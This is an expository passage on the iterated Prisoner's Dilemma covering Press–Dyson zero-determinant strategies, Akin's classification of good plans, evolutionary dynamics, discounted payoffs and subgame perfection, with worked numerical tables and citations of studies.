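A player with a good strategy never defects first, so against AllC she earns 2 points per round less than she would by always defecting. She also loses out, though by less, against anyone who forgives too readily. Against (1,1/2,1,1/2), for example, she gets 3 but could average 3.25 by alternating between cooperation and defection.

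Against AllD, a plan loses payoff by forgiving. Only cd and dd occur in the long run, so the zero product gives (1−p2)·v2 = p4·v4. X is therefore exploited in a share v2 = p4/(1−p2+p4) of rounds, and with the conventional payoffs she averages 1 − v2. Grim and TFT have p4 = 0 and lose nothing. A generous plan has p4 > 0, so X earns less than the 1 she could get by always defecting. Under the same payoffs every good plan has p4 < 1−p2, so v2 is less than 1/2 and X averages more than 0.5.

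### Learning the opponent's plan

A finite number of bad rounds does not change a long-run average payoff, so a player can spend the first rounds estimating an opponent's plan, as *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests. The argument below extends this idea and is not in that paper.

Suppose X uses a Markov plan whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. One of Y's 32 deterministic Markov strategies (sixteen plans, each with two possible first moves) is then a best reply. In stage k = 1, 2, 3, ..., Y tests each strategy for 100k rounds, then plays the one with the highest score for another 10,000k² rounds. The share of rounds he spends on tests shrinks to zero, and because the tests get longer, so does the chance that he picks an inferior strategy. His long-run average is therefore as high as if he had known X's plan from the start.

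This works because a bad test does Y no lasting harm. Whatever Y has just done, X has some chance of cooperating and some chance of defecting next, so Y can always get back to the outcomes he wants.

A Grim player who makes the wrong move one time in a hundred has the strategy (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Y's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns 1.5, while AllD earns 1.04. An AllC player with the same error rate has the strategy (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), and AllD earns 4.96 against her. Y's testing routine earns him 1.5 against the first player and 4.96 against the second. But against a Grim player who makes no mistakes, the first test that includes a defection leaves him with at most 1 forever.

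No strategy does best against every Markov opponent, because some of them punish forever. A Markov player can do this only if p3 and p4 are both zero. An opponent with a longer memory has more ways to punish forever, such as tolerating three defections and never cooperating after the fourth.

The learner is also vulnerable to extortion. Against the extortioner in the table, he would find that always cooperating gives him the highest payoff, and would settle for 1.91 while X collected 3.73. An X who knew she faced such a learner would have an incentive to extort him.

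### What Press and Dyson meant by "dominate"

The title of Press and Dyson's paper describes roughly this situation. An evolutionary player, in their sense, adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering X's score or that she has a strategy of her own. Such a player ends up cooperating with an extortioner because every step towards cooperation raises his score.

Even a player who starts from AllD gains by cooperating a little. Suppose Y, facing the extortioner in the table, cooperates once after mutual defection and then goes back to defecting. He loses 1 point by cooperating. X cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and if she does, she cooperates for two rounds on average. Y gets 5 instead of 1 in each of those rounds, so his expected gain is 8·7/26, or 2.15, against a loss of 1.

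Press and Dyson simulated a player Y adapting to an extortionate strategy with an extortion factor of 5. Y started at AllD and took small steps that each raised his own score. In ten runs, which differed in how easily he could change each of his four probabilities, he always ended with the scores that result when he cooperates fully. Press and Dyson had no proof that every such path ends there, and the first step can go the wrong way if P is close to R.

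The extortioner therefore outscores Y and gains from his efforts, but her strategy isn't dominant. Against TFT she averages 1 per round, whereas cooperating would earn her 3.

If Y realises that X can change her plan, he can also respond to extortion by refusing to cooperate. This hurts them both, but he hopes it will make X lower her demands. Press and Dyson compare his position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If X's plan is fixed, his refusal achieves nothing. *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), describing Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 commentary, adds that two players who both understand this will each start by trying to extort the other, and both will do badly.

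Akin recommends that Y answer an extortioner with a complier. With the two plans in the table, the extortioner, X, then averages 2.2 and Y averages 1.4, about half a point less than Y would get by always cooperating. But X gets 0.8 less than the 3 she could get by switching to an agreeable plan, and she can't reach 3 while she keeps extorting.

### Scoring more than the opponent

In that match the extortioner outscores her opponent 2.2 to 1.4 but earns less than she would by cooperating. A player who cares about his own payoff and one who cares about his lead can therefore prefer quite different outcomes.

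An opponent who departs from cooperation with a complier always outscores it. If X plays the complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) and Y always defects, Y gets 1.89 and X gets 0.78. Y leads by 1.11, but he gives up the same amount, since mutual cooperation would have given him 3. Against this plan, Y's lead always equals what he gives up, because X loses two points for every point that Y loses. *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses the biologists' word for this, spite, which means accepting a loss in order to inflict a larger one.

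Whether spite gives Y an advantage depends on how many other players there are. If Y competes only with X, he comes out ahead. If he plays against two compliers, who also play each other, all three total 3.78. He gets 1.89 from each complier, and each complier gets 3 from the other and 0.78 from him. With three compliers, he totals 5.67 and each of them totals 6.78.

Tournaments show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran 176 strategies against each other 50,000 times, in matches of 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. AllD and a similar program won the most matches, about 162 out of 175 each, and two extortionate strategies won about 150 and 146. None of the fifteen strategies with the most wins was among the fifteen highest scorers. The top scorer, a lookup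 table trained by an evolutionary algorithm, averaged 2.955 per round but won only about 48 matches, and TFT won none.

The best Markov strategy in that tournament came tenth, with 2.901 points per round. An algorithm had tuned its plan, (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.121), for total score. The algorithm did not use Akin's test, but the plan passes it easily and is therefore good, because 1−p2 is 0.478 while the two left-hand sides are 0 and 0.121. The plan also has p3 = 0, so a player who has started to retaliate keeps defecting for as long as the other side cooperates, which earns points from meek opponents.

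"Dominant" in the title of Harper and colleagues' paper means that the trained strategies win tournaments against this field. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well in every kind.

### Winning every match and dying out

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, replied to Press and Dyson from a biological perspective. In an evolving population, players using the same strategy meet each other as well as their rivals, and the more successful the strategy is, the more often they meet each other.

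Their main example is the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent's average payoff to 2. Against WSLS, its user averages 27/11, or about 2.45, and so wins every match against WSLS in the long run. The table gives the payoff of the strategy on the left.

| | against the equalizer | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | 2 | 2.45 |
| WSLS | 2 | 3 |

WSLS and equalizer players both earn 2 against an equalizer. Against a WSLS player, WSLS earns 3 and the equalizer earns 2.45. WSLS players therefore do better on average in any mixture, and the equalizer dies out whatever its starting share. Adami and Hintze saw the same decline in simulations with 1,024 players.

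They also let the four probabilities mutate in populations that began with only this equalizer. Over 50,000 updates, the populations moved towards a cooperative strategy, roughly (0.94, 0.23, 0.27, 0.42). The equalizer beats this strategy when the two compete without mutation, but its mutated descendants are usually no longer equalizers, even when the mutations are small.

Extortioners do no better, since two of them earn 1 each against each other. But if equalizer players can recognise their own kind, cooperate with each other and use the equalizer only on outsiders, they can displace AllD once they make up more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be short-lived, because rivals would evolve ways to counter the recognition.

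Their title refers to ZD strategies in general, but their argument covers only equalizers and extortioners. Compliers are also ZD strategies, and they earn 3 against each other.

### When a good strategy resists invasion

Akin studied populations with the replicator equation, a standard model in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its users' average payoff exceeds the population's. He proved that in any finite set of strategies where one is good and no other has an agreeable plan, the good strategy is evolutionarily stable, so once its share is large enough, it grows until the rivals are gone.

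By the classification, users of the good strategy earn 3 from each other, and anyone whose plan isn't agreeable earns less than 3 from them. When nearly everyone uses the good strategy, nearly every match is against one of its users, so its users do best.

AllD can be stable too. If none of its rivals always defects after mutual defection, each of them sometimes cooperates with a defector and so earns less than 1 against a defector, while defectors earn 1 from each other. Which strategy wins then depends on the starting shares. If compliers (1,1/8,1,1/4) make up a share z of the population and defectors the rest, compliers do better when 3z + 0.78(1−z) > 1.89z + (1−z), that is, when z > 1/6.

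An extortioner who starts by defecting earns only 1 against her own kind. If no rival always defects after mutual defection, every rival earns more than 1 against her. Akin showed that a population of such extortioners always loses ground to any of these rivals that enters it.

His results for ZD strategies competing with each other depend on the anchor and the slope. If all the slopes are positive and one strategy has a higher anchor than the rest, that strategy takes over from any starting mixture that includes it. The complier and the extortioner from the first table have anchors 3 and 1:

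| | against the complier | against the extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | 3 | 1.4 |
| Extortioner | 2.2 | 1 |

The complier earns more than the extortioner against either strategy, so it would be dominant if these were the only two. The extortioner outscores the complier whenever they meet, but it still dies out.

Akin also analyzed the case where growth depends on a player's lead over each opponent instead of the payoff itself. The ZD strategy with the lowest anchor then takes over, so in this example the extortioner would drive out the complier. The success of cooperative strategies in these models therefore depends on the assumption that growth depends on the payoff itself.

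When the signs are mixed, both kinds can survive. For example, the forgiving plan (1, 0.6875, 0.625, 0.625) has anchor 3 and slope −1/4, and it isn't of Nash type. An extortioner gets 3.31 against a user of this plan, more than the 3 that two users each get against each other. But the user gets 1.77 against the extortioner, more than the 1 that two extortioners each get against each other. The population therefore settles at five users of the forgiving plan for every two extortioners.

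### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

The condition that no other agreeable plan is present is a serious restriction because it excludes AllC. In a population of AllC players and users of a good strategy, everyone earns 3, so selection favors neither and the share of AllC changes only by chance. If that share drifts high enough, defectors can invade.

The table uses the conventional payoffs. The middle column gives the share a strategy needs before it can spread among AllD players. The last column gives the share of AllC players among the strategy's users at which a rare defector starts to do better than they do.

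| Strategy | Share needed among AllD | Share of AllC that lets AllD in |
|---|---|---|
| Grim, TFT | any | 1/2 |
| Complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) | 1/6 | 5/14 |
| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Generous TFT (1,1/3,1,1/3) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| WSLS | cannot spread | any |

A defector earns 1 from TFT players and 5 from AllC players, so he averages more than the 3 that cooperators earn from each other once AllC players are more than half of the population. The more forgiving strategies in the table need a larger initial group to spread and can tolerate fewer unconditional cooperators. WSLS does worst on both counts here because it is exactly on the boundary of the Nash-type plans.

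Other strategies have this problem too. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy, meaning one without random choices, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. Nowak cites their result to support the claim that cooperation is never fully stable.

TFT is a good strategy, but it can lose ground to a more forgiving one when two kinds of newcomer enter a population of TFT players together, though neither beats TFT alone. The first kind uses TFT but defects first, and gets only 2.5 from TFT players because the two sides fall into alternation. The second, more forgiving kind uses (1,1/4,1,1/4) and gets 3 from TFT players, exactly what they get from each other. When both kinds are present, the forgiving players get 3 from everybody, while TFT players get only 2.5 from those who defect first.

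### Finite populations

In a finite population, chance matters as well as selection. A mutant that makes no difference to anyone's payoff has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. Stewart and Plotkin called a strategy robust if no mutant has more than a 1/N chance of replacing it.

For a complier they found a simple test. If payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, a case biologists call weak selection, the complier is robust exactly when its slope m is at least (N+1)/(2N−1). Suppose the complier's user loses ℓ points, compared with full cooperation, when she meets a mutant. The mutant then loses m·ℓ. In the most dangerous case, mutants cooperate fully among themselves. Stewart and Plotkin's condition for robustness then reduces to

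(N+1)·ℓ ≤ (2N−1)·m·ℓ,

and dividing by ℓ gives the test. The required slope is 0.58 for ten players and 0.51 for a hundred, and it approaches 1/2 as the population grows. For two players the formula gives 1, which only someone whom nobody can outscore would satisfy. The complier (1,1/8,1,1/4), whose slope is exactly 1/2, misses the requirement by a hair in every finite population.

A mutant who cooperates with his own kind but not with residents has to tell the two apart. Computer searches have found strategies that do this. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance that one strategy would replace the other for every pair of 164 strategies. The best invaders were strategies that an algorithm had trained for total payoff. The best at resisting invasion used a handshake, a fixed sequence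 of opening moves by which players identify each other.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of 100 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. They started 1,000 populations with extortionate strategies and allowed only ZD strategies to appear. The average anchor rose from 0, the payoff of mutual defection in this game, towards 2, the payoff of mutual cooperation. When they then allowed all Markov strategies, the populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the robust compliers as they would have by wandering at random. But these compliers make up a very small part of the space of Markov strategies, so even that may not have been most of the time.

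WSLS is good at these payoffs because b is more than 2c, but it isn't robust under weak selection. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that replaces it, though they also found that selection strongly favours strategies close to WSLS. So a strategy can do well in simulations for long periods even if some mutant can replace it.

Their 2014 paper asks which strategies of any kind are robust under strong selection. Those that cooperate with themselves have company. In the simulations, populations spent more than 97% of their time near strategies that cooperate with themselves, defect with themselves or alternate with themselves. A plan that settles into mutual defection has p4 = 0, and in the donation game it is robust if

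p1 < 1 − (b/c − 1)·p3 and p2 < 1 − (b/c)·p3.

The table compares the sizes of this set and the set of good plans. Each figure is a share of the plans of its own type, where cooperators have p1 = 1 and defectors have p4 = 0.

| b/c | Good plans among agreeable plans | Robust defectors among plans with p4 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 46% | 21% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 37% |

Stewart and Plotkin found that the sizes of these sets predict fairly well how much time a population spends at each type. This is why cooperation collapsed in their simulation as the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c fell. If mutations raise the benefit and leave the cost unchanged, cooperation survives.

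### Large populations with many mutations

Those simulations used 100 players, and mutations were so rare that all the players nearly always had the same strategy. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami had already found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (2010) that the mutation rate, the rate at which players are replaced and the length of memory can all determine whether a population ends up cooperating or defecting.

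In the model in Nowak's 2026 paper, each player picks one random partner for an infinitely repeated game, and a player's score is the sum of her payoffs from all her games. Each player then either switches to a random new strategy, with a small probability, or compares her score with that of another random player and tends to copy whoever did better. A strategy's probability of cooperating after any outcome can't be exactly 0 or 1, so every strategy has a small chance of error after each outcome.

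With 100 players and one mutation in 10,000 updates, payoffs stay low in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. With 1,000 players and one mutation in 100 updates, Markov strategies reach the maximum payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma tested, including those in which alternating pays more than full cooperation. In the donation game, populations of up to 10,000 cooperate at high rates even when the cost is 99.7% of the benefit. When the cost is 95% of the benefit, good plans make up only about 2% of agreeable plans, so their share explains much less of the cooperation here than it does in small populations with rare mutations.

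None of these strategies is dominant because populations drift towards AllC. Nowak found that populations typically lose cooperation when players who reciprocate become too lenient. More mutation speeds this up in a small population, but in a large one it maintains a mix of strategies, which slows the drift. Mutation also shortens spells of defection, which end only when enough players with a strategy like TFT appear. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01% it spent more time defecting than cooperating, and above 5% new random strategies arrived faster than selection could sort them.

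The result depends on how mutants are drawn. In Nowak's main runs, each of a mutant's probabilities had a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1. When he drew the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, far fewer games reached the maximum. When he allowed only the sixteen strategies whose probabilities are all almost 0 or almost 1, Markov strategies did not reach it in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Those sixteen include close copies of Grim, TFT and WSLS, but no moderately forgiving strategies such as (1,1/4,1,1/4).

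## Discounted payoffs, from 2015

Akin's classification measures payoffs by long-run averages, which ignore any finite gain or loss and any defections that become rare enough. A Nash-type plan still limits how much an opponent can gain in total. The proof of the zero product adds up the changes in X's probability of cooperating, which can fall by at most 1 overall. So if X starts by cooperating, Y's expected total after any number of rounds is at most (T−R)/(1−p2) more than steady cooperation would have given him. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 2 points against TFT, 2.67 against (1,1/4,1,1/4), and 200 against the plan that mixes one part TFT with 99 parts Repeat. Y can reach the limit by defecting until X first retaliates, if the game ends at that moment.

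### A smaller weight for later rounds

Discounting gives each round δ times the weight of the round before it, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A player's payoff is then

s = (1−δ)·(payoff in round 1 + δ·payoff in round 2 + δ²·payoff in round 3 + …).

The factor 1−δ makes the weights sum to 1, so a player who gets 3 in every round has a payoff of 3. The same formula describes a game that continues with probability δ after each round, so players never know in advance which round will be the last. Roemheld (2013) uses this interpretation in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

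Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund extended the zero-product theorem to discounted payoffs in *Partners or rivals?* (2015). Let v = (v1,v2,v3,v4) now be the shares of the four outcomes, with rounds weighted as in the discounted payoffs, and let a(n) be the probability that X cooperates in round n.

1. X cooperates exactly when the outcome is cc or cd, so v1 + v2 = (1−δ)·(a(1) + δ·a(2) + δ²·a(3) + …).
2. Her probability of cooperating in the next round is p1, p2, p3 or p4, depending on the outcome of this one. Weighting every round accordingly gives p1·v1 + p2·v2 + p3·v3 + p4·v4 = (1−δ)·(a(2) + δ·a(3) + …).
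3. The sum in step 1 is a(1) plus δ times the sum in step 2. Therefore

v1 + v2 = (1−δ)·a(1) + δ·(p1·v1 + p2·v2 + p3·v3 + p4·v4).

When δ tends to 1, the term with a(1) disappears and the equation becomes the zero product of 2012. For any smaller δ, the equation also depends on X's first move. As before, Y may use any strategy.

If X starts by cooperating, a(1) is 1, and by the equation her discounted shares satisfy the undiscounted zero product for a different plan, δ·p + (1−δ)·AllC. To see why, suppose that games with random endings are played one after another. After each round, a new game begins with probability 1−δ, and X opens it by cooperating whatever has just happened. Over the whole series, a TFT player therefore behaves like someone using (1,1−δ,1,1−δ), a generous version of TFT. She forgives a defection whenever the game in which it occurred is over.

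### The conditions on a plan

Suppose X starts by cooperating and p1 = 1. The equation then reduces to

(1−p2)·v2 = (p3 + (1−δ)/δ)·v3 + (p4 + (1−δ)/δ)·v4.

This is the relation in the 2013 proof, with p3 and p4 each increased by (1−δ)/δ, and the rest of that proof goes through unchanged. Y can never get more than R if and only if

(p3 + (1−δ)/δ)·(T−R)/(R−S) ≤ 1−p2 and (p4 + (1−δ)/δ)·(T−R)/(R−P) ≤ 1−p2.

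If both inequalities are strict, Y gets R only when both players cooperate in every round. Cooperation in almost every round is no longer enough, because each round has a positive weight. Repeat no longer needs to be excluded separately. It fails the test because its left-hand sides are now positive and its right-hand sides are 0.

Hilbe and colleagues write the same conditions multiplied out, and their proof of necessity uses the same two replies as Akin's, AllD and (0,1,1,1), with a defection in round one. They call a strategy a partner if its user is never the first to defect and if any opponent who pushes her payoff below R also gets less than R. Akin calls such a strategy "good", but they chose a new word because they found "good" too general. Their "mild partner" corresponds to Nash type.

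### How much patience each strategy requires

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditions are (2/3)·(p3 + (1−δ)/δ) ≤ 1−p2 and p4 + (1−δ)/δ ≤ 1−p2. The table gives the smallest δ at which each strategy meets both conditions. The strategy is of Nash type at that value and good above it.

| Strategy, starting with c | Smallest δ | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grim (1,0,0,0) | 1/2 | 2 |
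| TFT (1,0,1,0) | 2/3 | 3 |
| Complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | 8/9 | 9 |
| (1,0.33,1,0.33) | 0.995 | 201 |
| Generous TFT (1,1/3,1,1/3) | none | – |
| WSLS (1,0,0,1) | none | – |

The numbers come from comparing what Y gains and loses by defecting once. He gains 2 points immediately. Against TFT he loses 3 points in the next round, worth 3δ today, so he gains overall unless δ is at least 2/3. Against (1,1/4,1,1/4) he escapes retaliation a quarter of the time, so his expected loss is only 2.25δ and δ must be at least 8/9 to deter him. Against Grim he loses 2 points in every later round.

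A WSLS player retaliates after the first defection and cooperates again after mutual defection. If Y defects twice in a row, he gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in the second, compared with mutual cooperation. Under long-run average payoffs, Y breaks even. With any discounting, however slight, he comes out ahead, so WSLS can't sustain cooperation at these payoffs.

A player who forgives more therefore needs a longer expected game to give her opponent a reason to cooperate. No Markov strategy works at a lower δ than Grim, whose threshold is (T−R)/(T−P), because increasing p2, p3 or p4 only makes the inequalities harder to satisfy. A longer memory doesn't help either. If Y always defects against an opponent who starts by cooperating, Y gets 5 in the first round and at least 1 in every later round. That is worth at least 5 − 4δ, which is more than 3 if δ is below 1/2.

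The payoffs affect how much a strategy's readiness to resume cooperation raises the threshold. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Grim and TFT both have a threshold of 1/3, so TFT's readiness to resume cooperation doesn't raise it. The threshold is 4/9 for (1,1/4,1,1/4) and 1/2 for WSLS.

A slow response also raises the threshold on δ. Mixing a plan with Repeat shrinks 1−p2, p3 and p4 in the same proportion, but the added term (1−δ)/δ doesn't shrink with them. A mix of 1% TFT and 99% Repeat has a threshold of 0.995, compared with 2/3 for TFT alone, so discounting rules out plans that let an opponent defect a hundred times before responding.

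### The 2013 set as a limit

As δ rises, the conditions loosen, and a plan that meets them at one δ also meets them at every higher one. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share of agreeable plans that are good grows as follows:

| δ | Good plans among agreeable plans |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% |
| 2/3 | 9% |
| 3/4 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 42% |
| long-run averages | 43% |

Every plan that is good under averages is good for all δ close enough to 1. Plans on the boundary, such as WSLS and generous TFT, meet at least one undiscounted condition with equality, so any positive addition to p3 and p4 breaks it. A plan can therefore sustain cooperation at some δ below 1 exactly when it is good under averages. The 2013 theorem's distinction between good and merely Nash-type plans thus determines which plans still work when players are even slightly impatient.

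The same boundary appears in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), which models changing partners. Each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, and a pair starts again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. Cooperative sequences have to start with some rounds of mutual defection, called a hazing period, which a player who cheats later has to repeat. If δ is close to 1 and players choose a first move and a second move that repeats for ever, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when T+P ≥ 2R.

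WSLS fails to be good under this same inequality, and for the same reason. A cheat gains T−R by defecting and loses R−P in one round of hazing. With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two rounds of hazing are necessary, and they deter him if 2δ + 2δ² is at least 2, so δ must be at least 0.62. Russell and colleagues also simulated which of the stable sequences populations reach. More starting points led to sequences with a long hazing period than to the sequences with the highest payoffs.

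### Are the punishments credible?

A Nash equilibrium can rely on a punishment that a player would not want to carry out once the other has defected. Selten's perfect equilibrium, usually called subgame perfection in repeated games, rules this out by requiring the two strategies to remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including those the players would never produce by following them.

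Under long-run averages, two stably good plans pass this test. By the convergence theorem, both players return to permanent cooperation after any history, so each averages 3 from then on. Neither can do better, because the other's plan limits every opponent to an average of at most 3 after any history. The same argument applies to all pairs of Nash-type plans that return to cooperation, including WSLS against itself and, by a result of Akin on generous plans of Nash type, generous TFT against itself.

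Two TFT players fail this test. If Y defects once, TFT requires X to retaliate, and the players then alternate between cd and dc and average 2.5. X would average 3 if she ignored the defection. Two Grim players pass, although they never cooperate again after a defection, because defecting is the best reply to permanent defection.

Discounting changes the result for the forgiving plans, because a player may now strictly prefer not to retaliate when her plan requires it. Suppose both players use (1,1/4,1,1/4), δ is above 8/9, and Y has just defected while X cooperated. Under his plan, Y cooperates next because X cooperated. He would do the same after mutual cooperation, so X faces exactly the same future in both cases. Since δ is above 8/9, she strictly prefers to cooperate after mutual cooperation, so she must also strictly prefer to cooperate now, but her plan requires her to retaliate with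 probability 3/4.

X's retaliation isn't credible, though she loses little by it. If she retaliates once and both players then return to their plans, she loses 0.05 points in total when δ is 0.9, and never more than 0.57 however patient she is. A finite loss like this doesn't change a long-run average, which is why the plan is credible under average payoffs.

A player who randomises after a deviation is playing a best reply only if both moves are worth the same to her at that moment. The simplest way to arrange this is for each player to make the other indifferent after every history, which turns both discounted conditions into equalities. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 5/6, one solution is (1,1/5,1,3/5), starting with c. Take Y's expected total from the present round on, with no factor 1−δ. It is 18 if X cooperates in this round and 15 if she defects, whatever Y does:

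| X now | Y now | Y's points now | Chance that X cooperates next | Y's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | 3 | 1 | 3 + (5/6)·18 = 18 |
| c | d | 5 | 1/5 | 5 + (5/6)·15.6 = 18 |
| d | c | 0 | 1 | 0 + (5/6)·18 = 15 |
| d | d | 1 | 3/5 | 1 + (5/6)·16.8 = 15 |

Y is therefore willing to randomise however his plan prescribes. If Y uses the same plan as X, then X is also willing to follow it, and the pair of plans is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

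Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki built equilibria on this principle in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002). In their game, each player gets only a private, imperfect signal of what the other did, so neither knows what the other remembers. A player who is indifferent whatever the other remembers doesn't have to guess, and the players can sustain cooperation when the signals are almost accurate.

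At δ = 5/6, the strategy (1,1/5,1,3/5) is credible but doesn't protect its user, X, from exploitation. It is an equalizer and not a good strategy. Y gets 3 whether he always cooperates or always defects, while X gets 3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Grim is the only deterministic Markov strategy that starts by cooperating, keeps cooperating after cc and forms a subgame perfect equilibrium with itself at these payoffs. TFT does not form such an equilibrium because a player who has just been exploited gets 5/(1+δ) by retaliating and 3 by forgiving, so forgiving is better for any δ above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 she is indifferent, but after mutual defection either player would gain by cooperating once.

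### Partners, rivals and the first move

Under averages a player can use a good strategy and also make sure that nobody ever outscores her in the long run, as Grim and TFT players do. Discounting forces a choice between the two, which explains the title of *Partners or rivals?*

If X cooperates in round one with any positive probability, an opponent who always defects gets more than she does, because he may exploit her and she can never exploit him. Against TFT with δ = 0.9, for example, AllD gets 1.4 and the TFT player gets 0.9. To guarantee that she never gets less than her opponent, X must therefore defect in round one. Hilbe and colleagues show that this condition, together with p4 = 0 and δ·(p2+p3) ≤ 1, is necessary and sufficient. A partner has to start by cooperating, so no partner strategy can guarantee this.

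If X instead defects in round one, an opponent who always cooperates ends up behind her. No first move guarantees equal payoffs against both AllC and AllD, so no strategy can force s_X = s_Y under discounting, although TFT does so under average payoffs.

The other ZD strategies survive if δ is high enough, but they depend on the first move. A complier must start by cooperating and an extortioner by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues give an example at δ = 0.8 in which the two use the same plan, (1,1/8,3/4,0):

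| X's first move | Line that X enforces | Y always cooperates (X, Y) | Y always defects (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 3 − s_X = 2·(3 − s_Y) | 3, 3 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| d | s_X − 1 = 2·(s_Y − 1) | 3.5, 2.25 | 1, 1 |

With discounted payoffs, X's opening move determines whether X loses twice as much as Y or gains twice as much. Under long-run average payoffs, the opening move could not change in this way the linear relation that a strategy enforces between the players' payoffs.

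How patient the players must be depends on the line. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Autocratic Strategies for Iterated Games with Arbitrary Action Spaces*, give the smallest δ for the donation game. To enforce a gain or a loss χ times the opponent's, X needs

δ ≥ (b + χ·c)/(χ·b + c).

For b = 3 and c = 1, the required δ is 5/7 when χ is 2 and 0.6 when χ is 3. A more equal division takes more patience to enforce, and the required δ reaches 1 at χ = 1, where the shares are equal. As χ grows, it falls towards c/b = 1/3, which is also the requirement for an equalizer.

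McAvoy and Hauert derived these limits for a wider game, in which players choose how much to donate, not just whether to donate. They found that X can enforce such a line while donating either nothing or the maximum each round, even though Y can choose any amount in between. Her strategy must still specify a response to each amount he might choose.

In that game, two players can both earn less by donating the maximum than by donating a moderate amount. In one example, benefits level off as donations rise, so two players who donate the maximum get about 0.91 each, while two who donate a moderate amount get about 2.39. Two compliers anchored at the maximum donation are then not in equilibrium, because either could raise both payoffs by giving less. This problem can't arise in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is all or nothing.

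### Weights that leave the averages intact

Discounting isn't the only alternative to counting all rounds equally. Akin asked in 2017 which other weights preserve his results. Give round n a positive weight w(n), let W(N) be the sum of the first N weights, and divide the weighted sum of payoffs by W(N). He uses three conditions as N grows:

- w(N)/W(N) tends to 0, so no single round dominates.
- W(N) grows without limit, so early rounds eventually stop mattering.
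- The total of all changes in weight from one round to the next, divided by W(N), tends to 0.

The condition on changes implies the other two, and they imply it when the weights only rise or only fall. It is the condition required for Markov plans. Under it, limit distributions are still stationary and the zero product still holds.

Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy all three conditions, so the 2013 classification covers players who care less and less about later rounds, provided their interest declines slowly enough. The influence of early rounds fades very gradually, however, and after a million rounds the first thousand still carry 52% of the total weight. Ordinary discounting, in which weights shrink by a constant factor, violates the condition on W(N) because the weights have a finite sum, so the influence of early gains never fades to zero.

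Uneven weights can matter as much as impatience. Suppose even rounds count twice as much as odd ones, so that no single round dominates and W(N) grows without bound. Against TFT, Y can cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones. He then exploits X in the heavy rounds and she exploits him in the light ones, which gives him a weighted average of 5·(2/3), or 3.33. So TFT isn't even of Nash type with these weights.

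### A known last round

If both players know that the game lasts exactly 200 rounds, backward induction leads to defection in every round, no matter how patient they are. The same is true if the game ends at random but can't go beyond some round that both players know, however unlikely they are to reach it. A random ending supports cooperation only if another round is always possible.

The bound on early gains implies that, over 200 rounds against TFT, no opponent expects to gain more than 2 points over steady cooperation, or 0.01 points a round. An opponent gains those 2 points by defecting in the last round. Two players who overlook gains of that size can cooperate until the end. Roy Radner used this idea in 1980 to explain how firms might collude over a long but limited period. He replaced the equilibrium condition with a weaker one, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by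 changing strategy.

### Laboratory evidence

Experimenters reproduce discounting by ending a game at random. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó compared games that continued after each round with probability 1/2 or 3/4 with games of exactly two or four rounds, which matched their average lengths. As the theory predicts, people cooperated more when another round was more likely, and more in games that ended at random than in games with a known end.

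In a 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette varied δ and the payoff from mutual cooperation. The other payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The table gives the smallest δ at which Grim sustains cooperation, and the smallest δ at which it meets the standard of risk dominance, meaning that a player does at least as well with Grim as with AllD when she thinks the opponent is equally likely to use either.

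| R | Grim sustains cooperation | Grim is risk dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

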